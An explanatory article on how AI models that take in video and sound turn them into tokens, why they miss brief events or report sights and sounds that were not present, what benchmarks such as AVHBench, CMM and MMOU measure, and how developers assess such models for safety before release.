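# AI models that see and hear: how they hallucinate, how far hallucination has fallen, and what this means for safety assessment

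## Models that see and hear, hallucination, and safety assessment

An omni-modal model is a single AI model that takes in text, sound, and images or video. Like a text chatbot, it is a large neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, of a picture or of sound. The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni", and OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) presented it as the company's first model to combine all of these kinds of data. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni among the more recent ones.

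Talking to a model, with or without a camera, has become ordinary. More than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Google released new conversation models in September 2026, which Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) called the company's most advanced for live dialogue in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. On 19 November OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1, a successor to GPT-Live, to outside developers, who can build it into their websites, apps and customer-service lines, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

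Models that see and hear sometimes make false statements or describe sights or sounds that were not in their input. Both errors are called hallucination. Developers used text-only models to work out most of their methods for measuring hallucination and for judging whether a model is safe to release.

### One question, three designs

When ChatGPT's voice mode gained live camera video, TechRadar's *ChatGPT adds eyes to its voice* used the example of making coffee in a French press. Suppose someone doing this points a phone at the pot and asks aloud, "Can I push this down yet?" while a kitchen timer beeps in the background.

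A text-only model can take in none of this. The person has to type a description, perhaps that the coffee has been steeping for four minutes and the plunger is still up, and the model answers from those words and what it learned about coffee in training. Its advice may be bad, but it cannot misreport how the pot looks, because it never received a picture. The person has also done much of the work for the model by deciding what was worth typing.

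A cascaded voice system runs three models in sequence. The first transcribes speech, the second writes a reply to the transcript, and the third reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. In the kitchen example, the first model transcribes the recording as "Can I push this down yet?", which leaves out the beeping and any impatience in the voice. The transcript doesn't specify what "this" is, so the system must also give the text model a camera frame, if it accepts images, or a caption from another model, which helps only if it mentions the plunger.

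When OpenAI replaced this arrangement, it said that GPT-4, in the middle of the chain, had no direct access to tone, background noise or multiple speakers, and could not laugh or sing in reply. It also reported average waits of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the text model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. A chain does help testers by leaving a written record between the models. If the answer about the coffee is wrong, a tester can read the transcript and see whether the first model transcribed the question incorrectly.

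An omni-modal model turns camera frames and sound into tokens, and a single network processes them together with any text. OpenAI trained GPT-4o this way and reported an average response time to audio of 320 milliseconds. The beep, the tone of voice and the raised plunger can now all reach the network that composes the answer. But without separate links, there is no written record passing between them, so an assessor can no longer tell from a wrong answer alone whether the network missed the beep, misread the picture or reasoned badly about coffee.

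A model does not necessarily use everything it receives. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* points out that the picture alone is often enough to answer a question meant to test sight and hearing together, so evaluations overestimate how well a model combines the two. In the French press example, a model could see a full pot, say "yes, go ahead", and be right even if the timer had no effect on its answer.

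A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time instead of taking turns. Delegation means that a live model hands a harder task to a slower, stronger model while the conversation continues, so the system again depends on more than one model. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, does both. At launch it passed web searches and harder reasoning to GPT-5.5 in the background. Newer voice products do not always support more senses than older ones, however. OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT without video or screen sharing, so anyone who wanted either feature in July had to go back to one of the older voice modes.

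### Hallucination, omission and lying

A factual hallucination is a confident but false statement about the world. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know or asked where the person had seen the letters.

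A perceptual hallucination is a statement that contradicts, or is not supported by, the picture or sound the model was given. If a model is asked what can be heard in a silent video of a dog and answers that the dog is barking, it is hallucinating, even if the dog really was barking when someone shot the video. Checking a perceptual claim requires the recording, rather than the knowledge of the world needed to check a factual claim. A model can also perceive something correctly and still make a false factual claim, for example by accurately reading out a road sign that gives the wrong distance and then saying that the distance is right.

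The dog example also shows a narrower type of perceptual hallucination, called cross-modal hallucination, in which input from one sense causes a false report about another. The picture of the dog led the model to report a sound. This seems to be common. *SVHalluc* (2026) cites an earlier test, AVHBench, which found that models with both sight and hearing often report that a visible object is making a noise without using the audio. *AVI-Bench* (2026) tested a range of omni-modal models and reports that they had promising scores on its hallucination tasks but remain vulnerable when sound and picture conflict.

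A model's language prior can also cause perceptual errors, even when only one sense is involved. This prior is what the model predicts from text patterns alone, before it uses the picture or sound. For example, text often describes dogs barking and kettles whistling. A model that relies on such patterns will often be right about an ordinary kitchen but will go wrong when the kitchen is unusual.

Omission is a different failure, in which the model does not mention something that is there. If the glass of the French press is cracked and the model says to push, everything in the reply may be consistent with the picture, and the hot coffee may still burn the person. A count of hallucinations would miss this. It would also make a model that says very little look better, since a short description contains fewer claims that could be false. For someone relying on the camera to notice hazards, omission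 may well be more serious than hallucination.

Hallucination also differs from lying. A liar believes one thing and says another in order to mislead, but many hallucinations show no sign of a settled belief. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong, and then three different wrong dates for his birthday. This pattern is called confabulation, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets such shifting answers as the absence of a stable belief. If the model has no stable belief about the answer, it can't be lying. But when a model repeats the same falsehood ten times, the repetition alone doesn't show whether the model picked it up from its training data or is misreporting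 something it represents correctly inside.

### Abstention, and why accuracy hides guessing

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A model can abstain about a picture ("I can't tell from this angle whether the plunger is down") or about a fact ("I don't know what PGGB stands for").

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, gives no credit for abstaining. If a model guesses a birthday it has no information about, it will be right about once in 365 tries, and a wrong guess scores the same as abstaining. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 95 out of 100 questions and invents answers to the other five. It will score at least 95%, and a second model that has learned the same 95 answers but abstains on the rest will score the same or slightly worse.

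Two measures help show how much a model guesses. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly among the questions it either gets wrong or declines to answer. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below give its figures, and the hallucination rate is calculated from them.

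| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong answers (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate | about 33% | about 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers, because it almost never abstained. OpenAI calls the third row the "rate of hallucination", which is one reason published figures under that name can be hard to compare.

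The newer of these two models answered no more questions correctly than the older one. Its error rate fell by 49 percentage points almost entirely because it declined to answer more often, so the drop is not evidence of greater knowledge. That is still a real improvement for many users, but someone in a live conversation may feel differently if they hear "I'm not sure" every other time.

### What a safety assessment asks

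Before they release a model, large developers generally run safety tests and publish the results in a system card, which Google calls a model card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists recent cards, which cover updates as well as new models. GPT-Live-1.1, for example, has its own. The tests vary a lot, but they are meant to answer four questions: what the model can do, how it tends to behave, how it fails in use, and whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) touches on all four.

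Assessments of what a model can do focus on dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and calls this threshold "High". Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that neither version of GPT-Live, when working without delegation, could plausibly count as High in any of these areas. Such ratings can affect whether a product is released. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

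A model that is able to explain how to do something harmful may still reliably refuse. To test how GPT-Live tends to behave, OpenAI gave it recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and synthetic speech written to cover difficult cases, in areas such as self-harm and sexual content. Because OpenAI chose recordings on which its previous voice models had done poorly, the scores are a poor measure of how often problems occur in ordinary calls. They are more useful for comparing GPT-Live with those older models, which it mostly matched or beat. One exception was emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant.

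A model's failures in use are harder to predict. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes offline evaluations, which focus on conversations close to a worst case, from online measurements, which track how common a problem is among real users and detect changes in what those users do. Most published results are offline, and OpenAI states in the GPT-5.5 card that the results there are offline unless noted otherwise. But an offline test can include conditions of real use, such as a beeping timer, a bad camera angle or a person in a hurry, only if a tester thinks of them first.

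Safeguards include both the protections trained into a model and those built around it. Testers probe them by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. In a GPT-Live call, automated checks run on both sides of the conversation in real time, and they can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Timing matters more in a call than in a text chat because the caller may have heard half a sentence before a check interrupts it, whereas a text filter can hold back a reply until it has checked all of it.

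Safety assessment is more complicated when a model can delegate work to a stronger one. OpenAI tested GPT-Live's behaviour with delegation switched on, as customers would use it, but its conclusions about dangerous capabilities apply to the models without delegation. For delegated work, OpenAI relies on the stronger model's safeguards, so part of the safety case for the voice product rests on an assessment of a different model.

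Some parts of a safety assessment made for text plausibly still hold for live video and sound. A model that lacks the knowledge to help with a dangerous experiment still lacks it when someone asks aloud. But an error rate on typed trivia questions doesn't indicate whether a model will report hearing a dog bark when none did. Rarer errors raise a separate problem, automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A user who catches an assistant's mistakes every day will keep checking its output, but may stop after months without catching one.

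## How video and sound become tokens, and what is lost

A language model receives every character of a text prompt, though it may still misread or ignore parts of it. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. According to Google, a token in the Gemini models averages about four characters, and 100 tokens hold 60 to 80 English words. The tokenizer in Qwen3.5-Omni, an omni-modal model from Alibaba, works on the bytes of the text, so joining its tokens back together reproduces the original exactly.

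Video contains far too much data for a language model to process in full. A phone filming at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and 30 frames a second produces nearly 28 million pixels every second. Developers therefore discard most of the recording before passing the rest to the language model. If the discarded part contained the answer to a question, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

### From camera and microphone to the language model

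The Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how one system turns video and sound into tokens. The first step is frame sampling, in which software picks still frames from the video and drops everything between them. Qwen3.5-Omni varies its frame rate. Gemini models take one frame per second unless a developer changes the setting, according to Google's guide to video input.

Next, the software cuts each frame into small square patches. A visual encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, processes the patches together, so each patch's numbers also reflect its surroundings. Qwen3.5-Omni uses an encoder called SigLIP2. Developers usually shrink the result further. In Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, NVIDIA uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, merges every four resulting tokens into one, and compresses every two video frames into one. A 720p frame has 3,600 such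 patches, so this would leave an average of 450 tokens per frame.

Qwen3.5-Omni processes sound separately. It first converts the recording to 16,000 measurements per second, then turns these into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder shortens the chart 16-fold, so each audio token covers 160 milliseconds and a second of sound becomes about six tokens.

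The model now has to match the audio and video in time. To tell whether a kitchen timer went off before or after a hand touched the coffee pot, it has to match the right beep to the right frame. Qwen3.5-Omni interleaves audio and video tokens and numbers their positions by time, with one step for every 160 milliseconds. The Qwen team found that in long videos these numbers became too sparse for the model to follow well, so Qwen3.5-Omni also puts the time in seconds, written as text, before each chunk of video. *WeMM-Video* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design, with ten audio tokens per second and written timestamps. *OmniVinci* (2025) encodes time inside the tokens instead. It treats the numbers in each token as coordinates and rotates them by an angle that depends on the timestamp. Some coordinates turn quickly to mark small gaps in time, and others turn slowly to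 mark long ones.

The language model then receives the picture tokens, the sound tokens and the user's question as a single sequence. A language model trained only on text can't interpret picture or sound tokens. So in the first stage of training, the Qwen team left the language model unchanged and trained the encoders to produce tokens it could use.

### A token budget for ten minutes of video

How much of a recording survives depends on how many tokens the developer uses to represent it. Google's *Media resolution* lists the rates for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4: 70 tokens per video frame by default, 280 at high resolution, and 25 per second of sound. At one frame per second and the default rate, a ten-minute video takes 600 × 70 = 42,000 tokens for the pictures and 600 × 25 = 15,000 for the sound.

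| Ten minutes of video with sound | Picture tokens | Sound tokens | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 frame per second, default resolution | 42,000 | 15,000 | 57,000 |
| 1 frame per second, high resolution | 168,000 | 15,000 | 183,000 |
| 4 frames per second, default resolution | 168,000 | 15,000 | 183,000 |
| 5 frames per second, default resolution | 210,000 | 15,000 | 225,000 |

Timestamps add a little to each total. Quadrupling the detail per frame uses as many tokens as quadrupling the number of frames, so a developer with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between them.

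Someone who talks for ten minutes at 150 words a minute says 1,500 words, which take about 1,900 to 2,500 tokens as a transcript. The audio takes six to eight times as many, partly because it also includes the speaker's tone and the noises in the room.

Other developers use more tokens for each frame. Qwen3.5-Omni has room for 256k tokens, which is enough for ten hours of sound but only about 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second. That is roughly 650 tokens per second of video, compared with 95 for Gemini's default.

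### The chance of missing a brief event

The language model receives no picture of anything that happens between two sampled frames. Suppose the software takes one frame every T seconds, and something is visible for d seconds, starting at a random moment. Let s be the time from the last frame to the start of the event, so that s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T. The next frame comes T seconds after the last one, and it catches the event only if the event is still going on, which requires s + d ≥ T, or s ≥ T − d. When d is shorter than T, the values of s that satisfy this cover a stretch of length d out of a total of T, so the chance is d/T. When d is at least as long as T, some frame always catches the event. Putting the two cases together:

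P(caught) = min(1, d/T)

If a model samples one frame per second from a video, a spark that lasts 0.2 seconds has an 80% chance of appearing in none of the frames.

Longer videos can lose much more detail, because developers sometimes cap the number of frames. For most of the benchmark results in *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, Google sampled one frame per second and then thinned these to at most 256. That leaves one frame every 2.3 seconds in a ten-minute video, which lowers the chance of catching the same spark to about 9%. An hour-long video has one frame every 14 seconds, and the chance falls to about 1.4%.

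Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because a frame can capture an event without showing what happened. A single picture of a hand on a plunger doesn't show whether the hand is pushing or lifting. The model needs at least two frames to tell, and an event is certain to appear in two frames only if it lasts 2T or longer.

A repeated event is more likely to be captured if the repeats are irregular. With three unrelated sparks, the chance that at least one appears in a sampled frame is about 49%. But a warning light that flashes exactly once a second, sampled once a second, will be at the same point in its cycle in every frame, so it will look permanently on or permanently off. A model that describes it that way will be wrong, even though the description matches every frame it received.

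In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this arithmetic. They generated 2,190 videos, each 24 seconds long, in which a ball hit a wall, a shape blinked, or a display switched from one state to another. They varied the number of events from zero to 12 and the rate from one every two seconds to four per second. Then they asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received one frame per second, to count the events.

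Gemini reliably counted up to 12 changes of state (in at least 80% of trials) as long as the changes came no faster than once a second. This fits the formula, because at that rate each state stays on screen for at least a second, so at least one frame must show it. At 1.5 changes per second, Gemini could reliably count only up to two. It could not reliably count even a single blink, and only 6.4% of its answers on the blinking videos were correct.

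### Faster sampling and second looks

Raising the rate to five frames per second would catch every event of 0.2 seconds or longer, but it would increase the tokens needed for a ten-minute video from 57,000 to 225,000. Gemini's settings allow this rate for video files.

Raising the frame rate helps less than the formula suggests. When Baskar and colleagues raised it to four frames per second, Gemini's accuracy at counting bounces rose only from 19.6% to 29.3%. At that rate, the times Gemini gave for the bounces hardly ever matched the real ones, even when its total was right. Accuracy reached 68.6% when the researchers gave it frames centred on each bounce, though the model may have inferred the answer from the number of frames.

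*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in less artificial material. Its 1,000 questions are each about a brief event in a different video, such as an object falling or an item flashing up on a screen. In a sample of 300 videos, 87.7% of the relevant events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, and most open models scored below 25%. Denser sampling improved some models. But in a subset checked by hand, many errors remained even where reviewers judged that the sampled frames contained enough to answer the question. In those cases the loss came later, in the encoder or the language model.

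An alternative is to let the model choose which parts of a video to process. Google's *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced a mode in which Gemini can search a video's frames, sound or transcript, load only the segments it selects, and resample a segment at a higher frame rate. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported the results from Google's charts. On 1H-VideoQA, a test using long videos, tokens per question fell from 397,600 to 47,700, while accuracy rose slightly, from 87.5% to 88.5%. On Minerva, a test of complex reasoning, token use fell less, from 80,900 to 33,600, but accuracy rose more, from 73.7% to 79.0%.

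Google chose and ran these tests itself, and it published no comparison of response times. It does note in its documentation that the extra steps can delay the start of an answer on short clips, and it recommends the ordinary fixed rate when a user needs a quick reply about one. A more basic difficulty is that the model needs some cue to pick a moment to resample at a higher rate. A question about a particular event or a bang on the soundtrack may provide one, but there is no such cue for a silent spark that nobody asks about.

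### Fine print, faint sounds and long sessions

Sampling discards whole moments, and the remaining frames lose detail too. If Gemini's 70 tokens covered a 720p frame evenly, each would stand for about 13,000 pixels, a square roughly 115 pixels on a side. Small print could fit inside one of those squares. Each token is a long list of numbers that can describe a good deal, so the token count is only a rough guide to how much detail survives. Still, Gemini gives a photograph 1,120 tokens by default, 16 times as many as a video frame. Someone who wants it to read a medicine label will probably do better to send a photo than a video. Google recommends the high-resolution setting for video only when the task involves dense text or small details.

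Sound is sampled without the gaps that video has. Qwen3.5-Omni's audio tokens follow one another without a break, so a 0.2-second beep always overlaps at least two of them, though the model may not use them. But other information is lost. A recording with 16,000 measurements per second can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, while young people can hear up to about 20,000. Gemini processes a video's sound as a single channel, so the model can't use differences between left and right to work out which side an alarm is on. Two clicks 50 milliseconds apart may share one of Qwen3.5-Omni's tokens, and the model can then tell them apart only if the encoder has kept them distinct within that token.

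Video sampled at one frame per second can miss brief events that the audio captures. If a glass cracks in 0.2 seconds, the model always receives the sound, but a frame shows the cracking only one time in five. The model therefore often receives a sound without its visible cause, and it may invent one.

The length of a session is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. For Gemini models with a window of a million tokens, Google puts the limit at three hours of video by default and one hour at high resolution. Live models can have much smaller windows. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists a window of 128,000 tokens for an older live model, due to be retired on 13 December 2026, and a default conversation length of ten minutes, which developers can extend. At 95 tokens per second, 128,000 tokens would last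 about 22 minutes. After that, a developer has to drop or summarise the earliest material. If a user then asks where they put their keys half an hour ago, the model may no longer have the frames that showed them.

A video that fits in the context window can still be too long for the model to use well. *Audio-Visual Flamingo* (2026), which describes an open model built for long videos, lists very long and dense videos as a remaining weakness, especially when the evidence is sparse or spread out.

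### How well models combine sight and sound

Token counts don't show how much these losses matter in practice. *MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measures performance directly, with 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 9,038 web videos. The videos average nearly 12 minutes, and the longest runs two hours. Eleven trained annotators watched the videos in full and wrote questions meant to require both the picture and the sound. Each question has ten possible answers, so random guessing scores 10%.

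| System | What it received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Video with sound | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best closed model) | Video with sound | 64.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (best open model) | Video with sound | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Pictures only | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Question and answer options only | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Sound only | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Question, options and captions from other models | 28.1% |

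GPT-5.2 scored 40.7% without receiving any video, which is surprisingly high and four times what guessing would produce. That makes it hard to accept Goel and colleagues' view that the text-only results confirm the wording gives little away. GPT-5.2 also wrote the wrong options, half of them deliberately unrelated to the video, and these may be easy to rule out. The best open model, which received both picture and sound, beat a text model that had neither by only six points.

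The last row of the table shows a cascaded system, in which one model described the pictures, another described the sound, and GPT-5.2 answered from the combined description. It did worse than GPT-5.2 with no description. A second text model, Qwen3-235B, also did worse with the description, falling from 37.5% to 33.1%. Goel and colleagues conclude that answering well requires a model that processes pictures and sound together. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. A summary of a 12-minute video will often omit the one detail needed to answer a question, and what it does include can make a wrong option look right.

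Models were weak at counting, ordering events, and finding a single moment in a long video, all tasks that sparse frames would make harder. Accuracy also fell as the relevant evidence came later in the video, with a sharp drop near the end. Goel and colleagues attribute this partly to poor retention of context, but poor retention alone would probably reduce accuracy most for the earliest evidence.

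When the researchers removed the answer options and had GPT-5 grade free-form answers from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct tied on clarity at 4.62. On correctness, Gemini scored 3.71 and Qwen 2.27. A user could not have told from the clarity of the answers which model was wrong more often.

Scores have risen a lot since March. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues reported results on a smaller version of the test. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 84.7%, about the same as people scored on the full set, and the best of their own open WeMM-Video models scored 74.5%. The smaller version's different selection of questions may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of a rise of more than 20 points.

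Adding sound doesn't always help. On *VideoOdyssey* (2026), a benchmark of very long videos, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate with pictures alone than when it also received sound or subtitles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus were most accurate with both pictures and sound. On questions that needed only the pictures, models did consistently well on television, tutorials and films but struggled with surveillance and first-person footage. First-person footage is the closest of these to what a phone camera supplies during a live conversation, and Goel and colleagues list it among the material they have yet to add to MMOU.

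## Why models report sights and sounds that were not there

Sparse frames and coarse tokens can explain why a model misses a sight or sound, but not why it reports one that was never in the recording.

Suppose the silent video of a dog shows it barking at a gate, and someone muted the sound after filming. If a model says yes when asked, "Can you hear barking?", one possible reason is its language prior, since the question alone can make "yes" a likely answer. The other is that the model may predict the bark from the picture and report it as a sound. The dog's jaws open and its body jerks, and most training videos that looked like this probably had a bark on the soundtrack.

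A tester can find out which cause is responsible by removing the picture and asking again. If the model still says yes when given only the question and a silent audio track, the picture can't be the cause, and the language prior is more likely. If the answer changes to no, the picture was probably the cause.

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, tried a gradual version of this. One of their clips shows a person planning a woodworking project with a hammer in view, but the sound track contains only speech and birdsong. Models may still report the sound of hammering. As the researchers blurred the video, models became less likely to report it, which suggests that the picture caused the error. Similarly, adding noise to the sound of a thunderstorm reduced false reports of lightning.

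Blurring had the opposite effect on a clip of someone using their fingers, with shoes on them, to ride a skateboard. When asked whether the clip showed shoes worn on feet, the model was more likely to wrongly answer "yes" as the blur increased. The blurred picture gave less evidence against the usual association of shoes with feet, so the model relied on that association. Each of these experiments used a single clip, so they show that both causes exist but not how common either is.

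These expectations seem to come at least partly from training data. Leng and colleagues measured how often two things appear together in captions. For a dog and barking, the formula is:

co-occurrence score = captions with both ÷ (captions with a dog + captions with barking)

If 1,000 captions mention a dog, 400 mention barking and 350 mention both, the score is 350 ÷ (1,000 + 400) = 0.25. The highest possible score is 0.5, when neither ever appears without the other. In three open models, false reports tended to involve pairs with higher scores. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the models had learned to infer one thing from the other.

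### AVHBench and CMM

To test for these errors on a larger scale, researchers need clips in which the sights and sounds don't match. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,136 videos and 5,302 yes-or-no questions about them. Of the videos, 1,106 are real recordings, and each of the other 1,030 has the soundtrack of a different video.

They also needed to know what was visible and audible in each clip. An image-tagging model listed the visible objects, and GPT-4 used these tags and existing captions to sort the contents into groups, such as visible but silent objects and off-screen sources of sound. Human annotators then corrected the results. For the muted dog, a visible but silent object, the question would be whether the dog is making a sound. Other questions test for the reverse error, such as reporting a visible bell because one is ringing off-screen. The correct answers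 are split evenly between yes and no.

PandaGPT did best of the six models on both kinds of hallucination, correctly answering 61.3% of questions about sounds and 58.5% of questions about sights. Guessing would score 50%. When the models received only the sound for questions about sounds and only the visuals for questions about sights, 11 of the 12 scores rose. OneLLM's accuracy on questions about sights rose from 53.7% to 76.5% without the sound.

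This suggests that the extra sense was interfering, but Kim and colleagues note that PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA had no audio in their training. When such a model says that a silent dog is barking, the reason may be that it never learned to interpret sound, rather than that the picture overrode the audio.

AVHBench may also not be misleading enough for newer models. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on the benchmark's questions about sounds was 75.6% with the video and 73.0% without it. If the video had been misleading the models, removing it should have raised their accuracy.

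Leng and colleagues built the CMM benchmark to separate the causes. It has six subsets of 200 clips each, and each clip has one question about something present and one about something absent. The table shows how Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, did on each subset in 2024.

| CMM subset | Example of the error | Said yes when the thing was present | Said no when it was absent |
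| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual dominance | Reporting hammer blows because a hammer is in view | 82.5% | 34.0% |
| Audio dominance | Reporting visible lightning because of thunder | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| Language dominance | Reporting shoes on feet when they are on fingers | 78.5% | 61.5% |
| Visual-language | Reporting a phone because a person is in view | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| Audio-language | Reporting barking when a dog only whimpers | 94.0% | 14.5% |
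| Visual-audio-language | Reporting a tree because birds are singing | 86.0% | 67.0% |

The muted dog is an example of visual dominance. In that subset, Gemini wrongly answered yes to 66% of the questions about absent sounds. In the audio dominance subset, it wrongly answered yes to only 18% of the questions about absent sights. Leng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger amount of visual data in training.

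Gemini did even worse on the audio-language clips, which have no picture, so a model can report a bark that isn't there without seeing a dog. But some of these errors may have a simpler cause: the model may have mistaken a whimper for a bark, since the two sound fairly similar.

Leng and colleagues found that larger language models had a weaker language prior, although they might be expected to have a stronger one because they have learned more from text. On language-dominance questions about absent things, LLaVA-OneVision, which takes pictures but no sound, correctly answered no 55.0% of the time with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters and 75.5% of the time with one of 72 billion. Size made little difference on the visual-language subset, where the smallest version already scored 91.5%.

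Yes-or-no questions also give a hint, because a question about barking mentions barking. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) avoids this by replacing the soundtrack with silence and asking the model to describe the audio. An AI judge then sorts the answers into those that report silence, those that describe a sound, and those that only describe the picture. The test would count a description of barking in the muted clip as a hallucination. The test also includes videos with their original sound, to catch models that claim a mismatch when there is none.

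### Sounds that reach the model but not the answer

These tests can't show whether a model failed to interpret the audio or interpreted it correctly and then didn't use the result.

Selvakumar and colleagues looked inside the model to find out. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 500 clips. They kept the original sound in half of the clips and replaced it in the rest with sound from another clip, choosing pairs with dissimilar captions so that the model could not guess the sound from the picture. They asked the model to describe what it saw and heard, and a second language model scored its description of the sound against human-written captions.

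The model scored 60% on the original clips and 23% on the swapped ones. In one swapped clip, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack has a crying baby and a child talking. The model mentioned a child speaking but also described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct".

This language model processes its input through a stack of 36 layers. At each layer, the researchers took the numbers at the positions of the sound tokens and applied the step that normally turns the last layer's output into a word. This technique, called the logit lens, produced words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. The decoded words scored 61.4% when the judge compared them with the real sounds. Correct words often appeared among the decoded words even when the model's written description left the sound out.

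The gap between 61.4% and 23% probably exaggerates the loss, because the judge deducted marks from the written descriptions for invented sounds, while the score for the decoded words measured only how many of the real sounds appeared among them. But two other open models showed the same pattern, including MiniCPM-o 2.6, which scored 75.4% for the decoded words and 22.1% for the descriptions.

Selvakumar and colleagues then examined attention, the mechanism by which each new word of an answer draws on earlier tokens. In the first few layers, 40–50% of attention went to sound tokens. That share then fell almost to zero, while the share going to the picture rose to 20–40% in layers 15 to 30.

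Attention figures alone can't show that the picture was causing the errors, so the researchers blocked the path from the picture tokens to the words of the answer, nine layers at a time. Blocking it in the final layers improved the model's descriptions of the swapped sounds by about 50% in relative terms. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it shows the effect of changing a single path. On the original clips, blocking the path from the sound tokens reduced performance by only about 10%, which suggests that the model's descriptions of sounds had been based mostly on the picture.

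The bias may come from how developers build these models, often by adding sound to a model that already handles pictures and text. To test this, the researchers gave a related model, Qwen2.5-VL, the same pictures without sound, along with the description Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. For 66% of the words describing sounds, the word Qwen2.5-VL rated most likely to come next was the one Qwen2.5-Omni had used. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because a model needs no sound to continue a description such as "I hear the sound of a helicopter flying over a".

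This evidence doesn't fully explain the case of the muted dog, because that clip is silent and every swapped clip contained a real sound that the model could miss. The study doesn't show whether a model has an internal representation of silence that the picture then overrides. It also covered mainly non-speech sounds and only open models.

### Questions that contain a false detail

A user can also mislead a model by accident. For example, someone who assumes that the dog in the muted clip can be heard barking might ask, "When the dog barks loudly, which way does it turn?" The model should point out the mistake, but it can instead answer "left".

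Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, tested this with 500 film clips of one to five minutes. They used a language model to write four questions for each clip, and checked all 2,000 by hand. One pair of questions is about a sight and the other about a sound. Both questions in a pair mention a detail and then ask about something else in the scene. They are identical except that one gets the detail wrong, such as by calling a maroon polo shirt blue. Each question comes with four possible answers and two options for reporting that the visual or the audio detail is wrong.

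The researchers tested eight open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows four of the nine.

| Model | Correct on true questions about sights | Correct on true questions about sounds | Caught a false visual detail | Caught a false audio detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 71.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% | 66.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 46.6% | 72.8% | 23.6% |
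| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 53.8% | 94.0% | 48.6% |

Seven of the eight open models did about as badly as those in the first two rows, catching at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio ones. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini caught many more, but they also rejected valid questions. False audio details may also have been harder to check because they tended to be vaguer, such as a style of music rather than the colour of a shirt.

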